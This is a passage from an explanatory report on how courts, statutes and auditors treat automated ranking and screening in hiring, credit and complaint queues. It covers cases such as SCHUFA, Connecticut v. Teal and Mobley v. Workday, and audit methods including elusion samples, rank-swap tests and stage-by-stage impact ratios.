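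The hiring manager example shows why it matters which cases a court counts. All 950 applicants below the software's cut-off fail, even though the manager looks independent because she rejects 45 of the 50 people it recommends, or 90%. The "almost all cases" in SCHUFA were people with poor scores, and on that reasoning the 950 have a strong argument that the software decided against them. The argument is weak for the 45 whose applications she read and rejected.

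Reliance can also differ from client to client. Suppose one bank refuses 98% of people with poor scores, while another asks for payslips and refuses 60%. The credit agency runs the same calculation for both, but its score probably counts as a decision only for the first bank's applicants. The agency therefore has to know how each client uses its scores to work out its own legal duties.

The test also fits queues poorly. If investigators eventually read every complaint, the score determines only how long each person waits. A long enough delay could have a significant effect, but a lawyer would have to argue that the delay itself was a decision. An applicant ranked 40th out of 50 would have similar trouble, because the manager could have read her application.

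### What the person can learn about the score

Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* points out that the SCHUFA judgment left open how much a scoring company must explain. The CJEU addressed this in February 2025, in a case where an Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the explanation must let the customer understand and challenge the decision.

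To meet that duty, a company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Handing over a formula that few people could follow does not do this. The court suggested that telling the person how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the material to a court or data-protection authority, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

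An applicant needs one more piece of information to understand a hiring rank than to understand a credit score. Suppose she learns that she scored 78 and lost four points for a gap in her employment. She can check whether the gap is real. But if recruiters see only the top fifty applicants, she also needs to know that the fiftieth scored 81 that week, because 78 might have been enough a month earlier.

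### Human involvement that counts

Organizations can avoid Article 22 by having a person make the decision, but under guidelines that European regulators adopted in 2018, "token" involvement does not count. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result and must consider all the relevant data. A clerk who confirms scores at four minutes a file might have the authority but could hardly consider all the data.

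Courts have applied the same idea. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that the staff's role in most of them was little more than symbolic. Two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court considered software that sorted job seekers by their chances of finding work. Counselors were supposed to make the final decision. The court held that this did not settle the matter, because the calculation might still determine a person's group, and it sent the case back for further findings.

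In both cases the judges wanted to know what reviewers did, which a written policy can't establish. A low override rate doesn't establish it either, as the VioGén figures showed. Records of how long reviewers spent and which documents they opened would help more.

Britain's version of the rule, in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, took effect in February 2026. It defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying the definition must consider, among other things, how far the decision came from profiling, meaning automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

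The Act also removed most of the old prohibition. Organizations may now make solely automated decisions for most purposes if they tell people about them, let them object and provide human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as data about health or religion. British courts may take account of the SCHUFA judgment but need not follow it.

The British test probably doesn't cover the Home Office's asylum summaries. Caseworkers decide the claims and are supposed to read all the evidence, which would count as meaningful involvement if they do. A summary could still omit the most important fact, but it is hard to call that omission a decision.

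### Judging each stage separately

American discrimination law addressed early screening long before European privacy law did. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, an employer can be liable for a practice with a disparate impact, such as one that excludes a racial group at a higher rate than others, even if no one intended it. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business.

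*Connecticut v. Teal*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1982, concerned promotions at a state welfare agency. Candidates had to pass a written test before the agency would consider them further. The two stages had opposite effects:

| | Black candidates | White candidates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Took the test | 48 | 259 |
| Passed the test | 26 (54%) | 206 (80%) |
| Won promotion | 11 (23%) | 35 (14%) |

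Lawyers compare such rates using an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. Federal guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, and the test's ratio for Black candidates was 0.68. But the agency then promoted Black candidates at a higher rate than White ones, and it argued that this "bottom line" was fair and answered the complaint.

The Court disagreed, five votes to four. Title VII protects the individual's opportunity to compete, and the Black candidates who failed the test had lost that opportunity, even though the agency later promoted other Black candidates.

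The same reasoning applies to ranking software. Suppose 800 White and 200 Black applicants apply for the manager's five posts, and the software's list of fifty contains 46 White applicants and four Black ones. The software has selected 5.8% of the White applicants and 2% of the Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.35. The manager then hires four White applicants and one Black applicant, which is 0.5% of each group. An audit of her hires would find equal selection rates, but under *Teal* a Black applicant ranked 51st or lower could still challenge the ranking.

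The decision applies most clearly to a stage that people must pass. Justice Lewis Powell pointed out in dissent that an employer could instead make a test one part of an overall assessment, so that only the final results would count. An employer comes close to doing this when it shows the manager all thousand applications with a score beside each name. The manager may rarely read past the first fifty, but no rule has excluded the rest, so a challenger would have to prove that the order of the list caused the disparity.

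Congress addressed part of this problem in 1991 by amending the law to require a challenger to identify the particular practice that caused the disparity, unless the parts of the process can't be separated for analysis. The exception helps an applicant whose employer blends everything together. If the employer logs each stage separately, she can identify the practice to challenge more precisely, but she also has a heavier burden of proof.

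Disparate impact rules protect only certain groups, a limit that better evidence would not remove. Career changers and people with gaps in their employment aren't protected groups, so the employer in the earlier example could ignore career changers for ten years without breaking these rules. They would have a claim only if the filter also fell more heavily on a protected group, such as women.

The federal government has also reduced its role. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, directing federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) removed its AI guidance that year. An executive order can't repeal a statute, though, and Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026) notes that Title VII and the federal laws on age and disability still apply to automated decisions.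 Private applicants can therefore still sue, and the largest case about hiring software is a private suit.

### Whether the tool takes part in deciding

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle applications, and got none of them. Once, he applied at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection within the hour. He sued Workday rather than the employers, and the company answered that a software vendor is not an employer.

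Judge Rita Lin addressed that answer in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). She rejected the idea that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley had found the jobs himself. But the federal discrimination laws define "employer" to include an employer's agents. She held that a company can be an agent if employers delegate a traditional function to it, such as rejecting applicants, whether it uses people or software to do so.

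In the order, the judge contrasted Workday with two vendors that would not be the employer's agents. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and drop everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker is not an agent, because the program takes no part in choosing whom to hire. Neither is an email service that delivers the rejections. Mobley alleged that Workday's tools recommended some candidates and rejected others instead of mechanically applying criteria the employer had set.

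She also described a hypothetical vendor that secretly builds its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers don't know this, so they have not discriminated intentionally, and if the vendor weren't an agent, it seemed that nobody would be liable for the intentional discrimination. Lazar and others have asked who holds power when a system's owner doesn't know what it does, and at least one court has found a way for the law to reach the party that does know.

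The judge did not find that Workday had discriminated, because at that stage she had to accept Mobley's plausible allegations as true. She dismissed his claim that Workday had discriminated intentionally.

The next question was whether software that never rejects anyone automatically can still take part in the decision. Workday's Candidate Skills Match tool compares a resume with a job posting and rates the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday said it didn't recommend or screen out applicants, and that its AI couldn't reject anyone without some action by the employer. In the same court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Judge Lin replied that participation is "broader than auto-rejections". An applicant labeled "low" could count as someone Workday had declined to recommend.

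Under the order, people could join Mobley's age claim only if they were at least forty and Workday's AI had scored, sorted, ranked or screened them without recommending them. The result also had to reach the employer, unless Workday had rejected them automatically. The judge left the lawyers to work out whether a rating of "fair" or "good" counted as a recommendation.

This definition covers much that the European test may not. An applicant who wants a court order to stop the practice doesn't have to show that employers nearly always followed the label, or even that she would have got the job. Her injury is having to compete on unequal terms. To get damages, she would have to prove more about her own case.

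It also has a gap. If an employer sets a rule in Workday that rejects everyone without a degree, Workday is in the spreadsheet maker's position, and applicants have to pursue each employer separately. They can't tell from the outside which kind of rejection they received.

In March 2026, Judge Lin confirmed that the federal age law protects job applicants, according to HR Dive. In July, she refused to let Workday appeal that point immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In May, a magistrate judge let Workday withhold its bias-testing data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client privilege covered the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it. Courts may therefore be unable to see the best evidence about a vendor's ranker.

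On June 22, Judge Lin allowed claims under California's discrimination law to proceed. As Maatman and colleagues describe in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, Workday had argued that its liability depended on whether its customers were liable. Following a 2023 California Supreme Court decision, she held that an agent is directly liable for its part in a regulated activity. The plaintiffs' allegation that Workday designed and ran its tools from California was enough to connect their claims to the state. People who live and apply for jobs elsewhere may therefore be able to sue under California law.

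### The fight over one case or thousands

The plaintiffs asked in September 2026 to represent classes of applicants defined by race, sex, age and disability. Duane Morris, a law firm that has followed the case, says their expert found rejection gaps of more than 18 standard deviations for Black applicants and more than 15 for women. The plaintiffs also pointed to rejections that arrived quickly, often at night or on weekends.

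A gap of 18 standard deviations is almost certainly not due to chance, but it isn't necessarily large. If about half of all applicants fail, a difference of 1.3 percentage points would reach 18 standard deviations with a million applicants in each group, while a thousand in each group would require a difference of about 40 points. In a lawsuit this big, chance can be an extremely unlikely explanation for even a modest disparity, and the plaintiffs would still have to show that Workday's tools caused it.

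Workday filed two replies on November 10. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes the company describing itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday opposes the classes and wants the judge to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim. It says there is no evidence its AI ever scored the overwhelming majority of them.

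The filings concern three features: Candidate Skills Match; Spotlight, which measures how well an application fits a job; and Fetch, which finds past applicants for new openings. Workday says that two different companies built them and that each customer chooses whether to turn them on. Workday also claims that most customers have never used Candidate Skills Match, according to a Reuters report carried by Boursorama.

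This is a better argument than the claim that vendors don't decide. In the hiring example everyone knows that a ranker made the list, but a real applicant sees only a rejection. If most customers left the feature off, recruiters working without it may have rejected many of the 15,000. Workday should be able to help establish whether the feature was involved, since it told the court in 2025 that it can see which customers have enabled its AI and, with their consent, which score Candidate Skills Match gave an applicant.

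Workday also says that the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features had no effect. If a feature cut older applicants' chance of an interview from 3% to 2%, they would lose a third of their interviews, but the share who were rejected or heard nothing would rise only from 97% to 98%. Applicants' own accounts can't reveal a difference that small, which weakens the plaintiffs' evidence as much as Workday's reply.

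The judge will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. If she breaks up the age group, its members could still sue one by one, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). The agency theory would survive, but few members would sue under it, because a single job application is rarely worth the cost of a lawsuit.

Individual applicants face another problem. *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI* (Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy, 2026) describes two recent cases in which the employer could defeat a discrimination claim without the court deciding whether the employer had used AI.

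### Scores as consumer reports

A lawsuit against Eightfold, another maker of hiring software, avoids the question of who made the hiring decision. In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in California in January 2026, applicants allege that the company profiles and scores them without proper disclosure. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, places the suit under consumer-reporting law, which governs credit bureaus and background checks.

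The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 covers companies that collect or evaluate information about people in order to supply reports to employers. An employer that uses such a report must tell applicants about it and get their permission. Before rejecting someone because of a report, the employer must give her a copy, and she can dispute mistakes in it. These duties apply however much weight the employer gave the report. The applicant doesn't need to belong to a protected group, so a career changer could use this law even though she couldn't use *Teal*.

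The theory is untested. Eightfold's opponents must show that a match score for one vacancy is a report in the legal sense and that Eightfold does more than supply tools for processing an employer's own files. The theory also wouldn't cover a ranker that an employer built for itself, because no outside company would be reporting anything. And a copy of the report would help only applicants the employer was rejecting because of it. An employer that reads only the top 50 of 1,000 applications might not think it had rejected the other 950.

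### What triggers the newer statutes

Recent AI laws try to define in advance which systems they cover. The EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses, including filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. But it exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares for a human assessment.

On its own, the second exemption could cover almost every system described so far, because making a shortlist is preparation for a manager's choice. The Act therefore adds that a listed system is always high-risk if it profiles people. A ranker that predicts how well each applicant would do the job profiles them. Software that converts resumes to plain text or spots duplicates can still qualify for the exemption because it doesn't profile anyone.

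Summaries fall between preparatory work and evaluation. Software that shortens an application without judging it looks preparatory, but it may leave out the one line that would have impressed the manager. Software that adds a comment such as "limited leadership experience" is evaluating the applicant. The provider makes the initial judgment about whether its product is preparatory or evaluative, and must document its reasons.

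Employers in the EU don't have to comply with the AI Act's high-risk rules yet. In July 2026, lawmakers postponed the rules for hiring and the other listed uses to December 2, 2027, and the rules for systems that are part of regulated products to August 2, 2028.

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 on hiring software since July 2023. The law requires an annual independent bias audit and notice to candidates. It covers software used to "substantially assist or replace" human judgment, which the city's rules define narrowly. Software qualifies only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

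The law applies if an employer gives a ranker's score 40% of the weight, an interview 30% and references 30%. If the score and the interview each get 40%, the law doesn't apply because the score no longer outweighs every other factor, although the same people may get the jobs. A strict cut-off before the interviews ought to count as reliance on the score alone, but employers decide for themselves whether they are covered. The rules also define a candidate as someone who has applied for a specific position, so a tool that searches old applications for people to approach probably falls outside them.

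SB 947, the newest of several California rules with different triggers, bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies "primarily" on one must have a person corroborate the output with other information, such as the worker's files or witness interviews, and must give the worker written notice afterward. Legal 500's *California Enacts SB 947* (2026) notes that the law never defines "primarily relies". SB 947 takes effect on July 1, 2027, and doesn't cover hiring.

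Two sets of regulations cover automated hiring tools in California. The civil rights rules, in force since October 2025, cover any computational process that makes an employment decision or "facilitates" a human one, which can include ranking candidates, labeling them or sorting them into a list. But these rules prohibit only discrimination. The state's privacy rules on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from January 2027, require notice and give people some rights to access information and opt out, whether or not the tool discriminates. The privacy rules apply only when software replaces or substantially replaces human judgment. They don't apply if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, considers it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the result.

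Connecticut chose a middle course in SB 5, signed in May 2026. Mills reports that the law covers technology whose score, rank or recommendation is a "substantial factor" in an employment decision, meaning it "meaningfully alters" the outcome. Since October 2026, employers there have been unable to defend against a discrimination claim by blaming the tool. Their duties to notify applicants begin in October 2027.

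Colorado's position is less settled. Its 2024 AI Act would have covered systems that were a substantial factor in important decisions such as hiring, lending and housing. The legislature postponed the act until June 2026, then replaced it with SB 26-189 that May, before the act took effect. The 2024 definition is therefore a poor guide to what Colorado employers must do now.

The table compares the triggers that apply to employers:

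| Rule | What triggers it | When it applies | A system it would miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | A listed use, unless exempt; always if it profiles people | December 2027 | Software that removes duplicate applications |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Score is the only criterion, outweighs each of the others or overrules them | Now | A score with the same weight as the interview |
| California SB 947 | Sole or primary reliance, for discipline and dismissal | July 2027 | Any hiring tool |
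| California civil rights rules | Makes or facilitates an employment decision | Now | An inaccurate ranker that treats protected groups alike |
| California privacy rules | Replaces or substantially replaces human judgment | January 2027 | A ranker with a competent reviewer who reads each file |
| Connecticut SB 5 | Meaningfully alters the outcome | October 2026 and October 2027 | A score that nobody can show made a difference |

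The narrow triggers give employers a reason to add a reviewer or change a weight, without necessarily changing who gets hired. The broad triggers are harder to avoid, but applicants have to show an effect they usually can't observe. "Meaningfully alters" is close to the right test for agenda-setting power. Applying it requires comparing the people the manager saw with those the manager would otherwise have seen, and the employer has that information.

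### Queues, routing and inboxes

Most of these laws protect people who want something that an organization can grant or refuse, such as a job, a loan or a visa. They offer little protection to a customer whom software sends to a chatbot, or to an engineer whose warning about a faulty part never reaches an executive's briefing. No one has evaluated the engineer in a way he could challenge, and the harm may fall on whoever is using the part when it breaks.

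The EU's AI Act lists some triage systems, including software that sorts emergency calls or sets priorities for dispatching police, firefighters and ambulances. An alert system that pushes other callers down the queue could therefore be covered. The list leaves out ordinary customer service, internal complaints and the sorting of reports on social media.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a hosting service such as a social media platform must tell anyone who reports illegal content, without undue delay, what it decided and whether it used automated means. Online platforms can't leave appeals against these decisions entirely to software. Closing a report unread after 48 hours, as Meta did with the post about incitement, would be hard to reconcile with these rules. The duty to tell people the decision covers only reports of illegal content, so a report that a legal post breaks the platform's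 own rules could still expire without the platform having to answer it.

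## How to audit every stage instead of the final approval

Suppose 500 people from group A and 500 from group B apply for the manager's five posts, and the two groups are equally qualified. The ranker fills her list of fifty with 40 people from group A and 10 from group B. She hires four from A and one from B.

| Stage | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applied | 500 | 500 | |
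| Shown to the manager | 40 (8%) | 10 (2%) | 0.25 |
| Hired, out of those shown | 4 (10%) | 1 (10%) | 1.0 |
| Hired, out of those who applied | 4 (0.8%) | 1 (0.2%) | 0.25 |

An auditor who checks only the hiring manager's approvals will find nothing wrong, because she hired 10% of the people she saw from each group. Her figures leave out the applicants who were screened out before they reached her, just as the majority party's record in House votes leaves out the bills that never reached the floor. *Connecticut v. Teal* lets applicants challenge the earlier stage, but someone must first measure how each group fared there.

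To correct the imbalance and hire equal numbers from each group on average, she would have to take 25% of the group B applicants on her list and about 6% of those from group A. An auditor who looked only at her decisions would then report an impact ratio of 0.25 against group A.

### Selection rates at each stage

The simplest audit counts how many people from each group enter a stage and how many pass it, then calculates the impact ratio. If every stage uses the same comparison group, their impact ratios can be multiplied to get the combined ratio. Three stages with ratios of 0.9 would each clear the 0.8 guideline, but their combined ratio would be 0.73.

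Small numbers make the last stage hard to judge. If the manager had hired three people from group A and two from group B, her impact ratio would have fallen from 1.0 to 0.38, with group A now worse off. When a process draws five hires from two equal groups, a split of four to one or worse happens by chance about 38% of the time. A split of 40 to 10 on the list would happen by chance less than once in 40,000 times. The ranking stage is the better place to look because it has more cases and a larger gap.

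An employer can combine vacancies to get a larger sample, but pooled figures can hide gaps in particular jobs, as they did in the pymetrics records. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the groups were equally qualified. In a real pool they may not be, so a low ratio is a reason to look at the discarded applications.

### Fair stages that make an unfair process

Auditing each stage separately can mislead too. *Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Strauss and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which 90 people from a majority group and 10 from a minority apply for two jobs. The company interviews 15 majority applicants and five minority applicants, so minority applicants are three times as likely to get an interview. It then hires minority interviewees at a third of the majority's rate, which gives 1.8 majority hires and 0.2 minority hires on average. Auditors who each checked one stage would report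 opposite biases, although the company hires an average of 2% of each group.

Stage effects multiply in this example because fairness at both stages is measured among people who would do the job well. Screeners often use a different standard. Suppose 100 applicants in each group would do the job well, but only 80 of them in group A and 40 in group B have resumes that meet the screener's criteria, perhaps because fewer people in group B had help writing theirs. The screener passes everyone who meets its criteria, and the manager hires one in ten of those who pass. Each stage treats the groups equally by its own standard, yet 8% of the people in group A who would do the job well are hired, compared with 4% in group B.

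Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, call a process fair if people who are similar for its purpose have similar chances. They prove that two processes can each be fair alone but unfair in combination. Suppose an employer considers everyone for a sales job first, then considers whoever is left for an engineering job. Ana and Ben are equally good engineers, so each would have a 50% chance of the engineering job if considered for it. Ana is also good at sales, so she has an 80% chance of the sales job and Ben has 20%. She therefore has a 10% chance of getting the engineering job (0.2 × 0.5), and Ben has a 40% chance (0.8 × 0.5).

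The proposed remedy is to randomly choose which job to consider each person for. With even odds, Ana and Ben would each have a 25% chance of getting the engineering job. But Ana's chance of getting either job would fall from 90% to 65%, and Ben's from 60% to 35%, so the employer would fill fewer jobs from the same people.

Order causes a similar problem. If a company interviews candidates one at a time and stops when it fills the post, the remaining candidates have no chance, however fairly it judges each person it meets. People with friends at the company may hear about the job first and so be interviewed earlier. Shuffling the candidates removes that advantage. Dwork and Ilvento conclude that testing the parts without understanding the whole system can't reliably show whether the system is fair.

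### Reading what the software discarded

Comparing selection rates between groups won't reveal good cases that a ranker drops from every group equally. Lawyers who use software to sort documents for a lawsuit check for such losses by reading a random sample of the discards, called an elusion sample. An auditor can do the same with a ranker's discards, mixing in some cases that the ranker kept and giving them all to a reader who doesn't know which are which. The share of sampled discards that the reader would have kept is the elusion rate.

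Suppose the reader checks 300 of 50,000 discarded cases and finds that none should have been kept. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is about three divided by the sample size, or 1%, which would mean about 500 wrongly discarded cases. If she had found three mistakes, the estimate would be 1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.2% to 2.9%, or 100 to 1,450 cases.

The importance of 500 lost cases would depend on how many good ones the software kept. Its recall is at least 80% if it kept 2,000, but could be as low as 29% if it kept 200. An organization should therefore ask for recall as well as the elusion rate, which nearly always sounds small when good cases are rare. In the earlier hiring example, eight of the 950 discarded applicants were outstanding, an elusion rate of 0.8%, but the ranker had missed 40% of all the outstanding applicants.

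A single vacancy is too small for this method to work well. If the manager spent ten hours reading 100 of the 950 discards, she would have a 41% chance of finding none of the eight outstanding people. If she found none, she still could not rule out as many as 26 among the discards. Her employer could instead read a pooled sample of 300 discards from 30 similar vacancies and expect to find two or three outstanding people. It could also read more of the applications just below the cut-off, where good ones are more likely, as long as it weights the results to match the whole pile.

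The same method works for complaints that nobody opened, alerts that a stricter threshold suppressed, and reports that expired in a queue. The IRS does something similar when it audits randomly selected tax returns.

### Changing the order on purpose

An employer can test how much the system influences the final choice by changing what it shows and seeing whether the choice changes. In a rank-swap test, the software swaps two applicants' places in a random half of vacancies, which measures the effect of position without shuffling the whole list.

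Suppose an employer runs this test on 400 vacancies and swaps the candidates in 5th and 40th place in 200 of them. Managers interview the ranker's fifth choice 30% of the time when she appears in 5th place and 15% when she appears in 40th. The difference is 15 percentage points, with a 95% range of about 7 to 23, so about half of her chance of an interview came from her place in the list. With 20 vacancies, the margin would be about 36 points either way, and the employer would learn almost nothing from the test.

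Swapping two applicants who are far apart in the list may hurt a strong applicant, while swapping neighbors hurts hardly anyone but has an effect too small to detect. The best pairs to swap have nearly equal scores but are some way apart in the list, if the employer can find such pairs.

The employer can test the cut-off in a similar way by giving five of the fifty places to applicants drawn at random from those ranked 51st to 100th, without marking them. If the manager interviews them as often as the applicants ranked 41st to 50th, the cut-off probably isn't separating applicants in a way that matters to her. An order test shows what influences the manager's choices, not whether they are good.

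Auditors can also rerun the ranker alone after changing one detail of an application, such as the name. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) applies counterfactual reasoning to one decision at a time and recommends sending any decision it flags to a person, since a faulty detector could otherwise harm the candidates it is meant to protect. The test takes little effort and needs no reviewer for the first pass. But changing the name leaves the applicant's university, career gaps and hobbies unchanged, and the ranker may be reacting to those.

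*Push and Pull* (Wojtowicz, Jain and Vincent, 2024) offers a way to measure how well a whole list serves its reader. It defines "pull" as the value a reader gets from a digital platform's ordering, as a fraction of the most the platform could give her. Suppose the manager values three applicants at 10, 6 and 2. With the standard position weights of 1, 0.63 and 0.5, the best order is worth 14.8 to her and the reverse order 10.8, so the reverse order has a pull of 73%. The paper's version relies on the platform's own estimate of what the reader wants. An auditor would do better to use ratings the manager gives before she sees the order, because the audit is testing the ranker's estimate.

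### Recording what reviewers saw

Most of these tests depend on records. For each case, an employer should keep the score, the software version, that day's cut-off, the place in the list and any label beside the name. It should also record which files the reviewer opened, how long she spent on each and what she decided.

The log adds a stage that the opening table left out. Suppose the manager opened 18 of the 40 group A applications on the list and 2 of the 10 from group B, because the ranker had put most of group B near the bottom. She would then have read 3.6% of all group A applications and 0.4% of all group B applications, a ratio of 0.11. Her employer may have believed that a person read every application on the list.

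Employers that don't keep such records have to rebuild them. *Pramana* (2026), a proposal for recording the evidence behind an AI system's claims, points out that auditing a black-box hiring tool means reconstructing each candidate's score from logs afterward. Under the proposal, the system would instead record each claim about a candidate, and its source, when it makes the claim. That record would also help rejected applicants contest the decision. For an AI summary, the equivalent is to keep the original document, the instructions and the text that the official read.

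A reviewer can open a file without reading it, and one who knows that the employer counts minutes can leave the window open. The log can also be used to watch staff. An employer could limit this by giving auditors figures for whole teams and releasing individual records only when a case is in dispute.

### Planting cases

An auditor can also plant cases at the start of the process and see where they stop. To test the executive's inbox assistant, for example, an office could send 60 realistic safety warnings, half from people the executive knows and half from strangers. If 27 of the 30 warnings from people she knows reached her briefing, but only nine of the 30 from strangers did, the office would know that the assistant was favoring familiar names. Unlike an elusion sample, this test doesn't need a reader to judge what mattered.

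The New York State Comptroller's auditors used this method on New York City's 311 hotline, which routes complaints about hiring software to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The department relies on complaints to find violations of the city's AI hiring law, Local Law 144. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring software never reached the department. A small number of complaints could therefore mean that few applicants had a grievance, or that most complaints never reached the department.

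Planted cases take up reviewers' time and can displace real ones. In hiring, the employer should remove an invented applicant before she takes an interview slot from a real one. Planted cases also need to vary in wording and quality, because a system that handles a clear warning correctly may still miss a vague one.

### What New York City's audits measure

Local Law 144 is the best-studied attempt to require audits of hiring software. Under the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a covered tool needs an audit even if the employer uses it only for early screening. For software that selects or classifies people, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. The law therefore covers an upstream stage that an audit of final hires would miss.

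For software that gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median, which is rarely the employer's cutoff. In the opening example, if 260 people from group A and 240 from group B score above the median, the impact ratio is 0.92, although the ratio on the list of fifty is 0.25. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues argued in *Local Law 144* (2023), before the law took effect, that this measure can't reliably detect bias because it ignores differences elsewhere in the range of scores. They worked at Holistic AI, which later conducted many of the audits.

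The law also sets no minimum ratio. In the department's example of a "culture fit" score, Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33, and nothing in the rule would stop the employer from using the tool. Only three of the 12 Asian women in the example scored high, and a fourth high score would have raised the ratio to 0.44.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected 116 of these audits from 44 published reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. In 83%, the auditor lacked the race or sex of some applicants, sometimes of most of them. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter by assuming that all the unidentified applicants belonged to one group:

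- lowest selection rate = selected ÷ (known applicants + unknown applicants)
- highest selection rate = (selected + unknown applicants) ÷ (known applicants + unknown applicants)

Suppose a tool selected 40 of a group's 100 known applicants, and 50 other applicants gave no demographic details. If all 50 belonged to the group, its true selection rate could be anywhere from 27%, if none of them were selected, to 60%, if all were. If the most-selected group's rate is 50%, the reported ratio is 0.8, but the true one could be between 0.53 and 1.2. Across the audits with enough information, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under this extreme assumption. The figure fell to 28% when the researchers assumed that the unidentified applicants had the same makeup as the others.

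Some audits revealed little about the employer that published them. The rule allows employers to pool their data with other users of the same tool, and Gerchick and colleagues found what appeared to be the same results in reports from several companies. The rule also allows invented test data when there isn't enough real data. Some auditors produced applicants' scores with a random number generator, which tends to give every group similar scores whatever the tool does.

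According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules also don't specify whether an audit should cover the tool alone, the whole decision process or part of it. Gerchick and colleagues recommend measuring disparities at every point in the range of scores and examining tools as part of the full hiring process.

### Few audits, and weak checks on them

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, and the researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. They couldn't conclude that the other employers were breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers them. Of the 26 that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

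Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that the students found were below 0.8. The later figure of 53% is much higher partly because it counts audits with at least one low ratio, and an audit can contain more than twenty ratios. The later study also had far more audits. Neither sample is representative of the tools in use. Auditors told researchers that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it, and one employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two categories. Publishing a bad result can help someone sue, so the employers with the worst figures have the strongest reason not to publish.

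The Comptroller's audit, published in December 2025, suggests the city was catching little of this. The department found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. DLA Piper reports that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and that the department agreed to most of their recommendations, including better complaint handling and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. A demonstration would help only if investigators also asked where the employer sets its cut-off. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how these tools affect employees.

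### What applicants value

Applicants seem to care less about audits than about who decides. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, showed 1,919 American job seekers pairs of imaginary hiring systems and asked which they would rather be evaluated by. Each person made eight choices. The researchers varied six features at random, so they could estimate how much each one changed a system's chance of being chosen:

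| Feature | Change in the chance of being chosen |
| --- | --- |
| Cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% | +0.285 |
| A human involved in the decision | +0.272 |
| Human review after a rejection | +0.156 |
| Option to ask for a human from the start | +0.129 |
| Meaningful explanation | +0.128 |
| Independent bias audit | +0.068 |

Having a human in the process raised a system's chance of being chosen by 27 percentage points, four times as much as a bias audit did. Applicants did not value the audit, the appeal or the opt-out more when the system made more mistakes. Wang and colleagues think this fits the idea that people value fair procedure partly for its own sake, though applicants may also have doubted that an appeal would work in a system that often made mistakes.

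Applicants drew little distinction between two quite different kinds of human involvement. Compared with a system in which AI decides alone, they gave an advantage of 0.287 to one in which AI makes suggestions and a human decides, and 0.257 to one in which AI screens applicants first and a human chooses among those who pass. Only the suggestion system lets a person see the applications that the software would reject. The gap between the two advantages was no larger when the software rejected more qualified people.

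The participants were recruited online and made hypothetical choices. They were told that a feature existed, but not how well it worked or how much of their time it would take. The results are good evidence of what makes a hiring system acceptable, but not of what protects applicants. In the opening example, a human made every offer and the disparity did not change. A rejected applicant can see whether she has a right to appeal, but she can't see that the ranker favors group A, so she may undervalue the audit that would reveal it.

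Appeals can also supply evidence. If reviewers reverse 30 of 100 appealed rejections, the employer has a reason to examine its cut-off. But people who appeal tend to think they have a good case, so the employer still needs to review a random sample of the other rejections to estimate how many mistakes there were.
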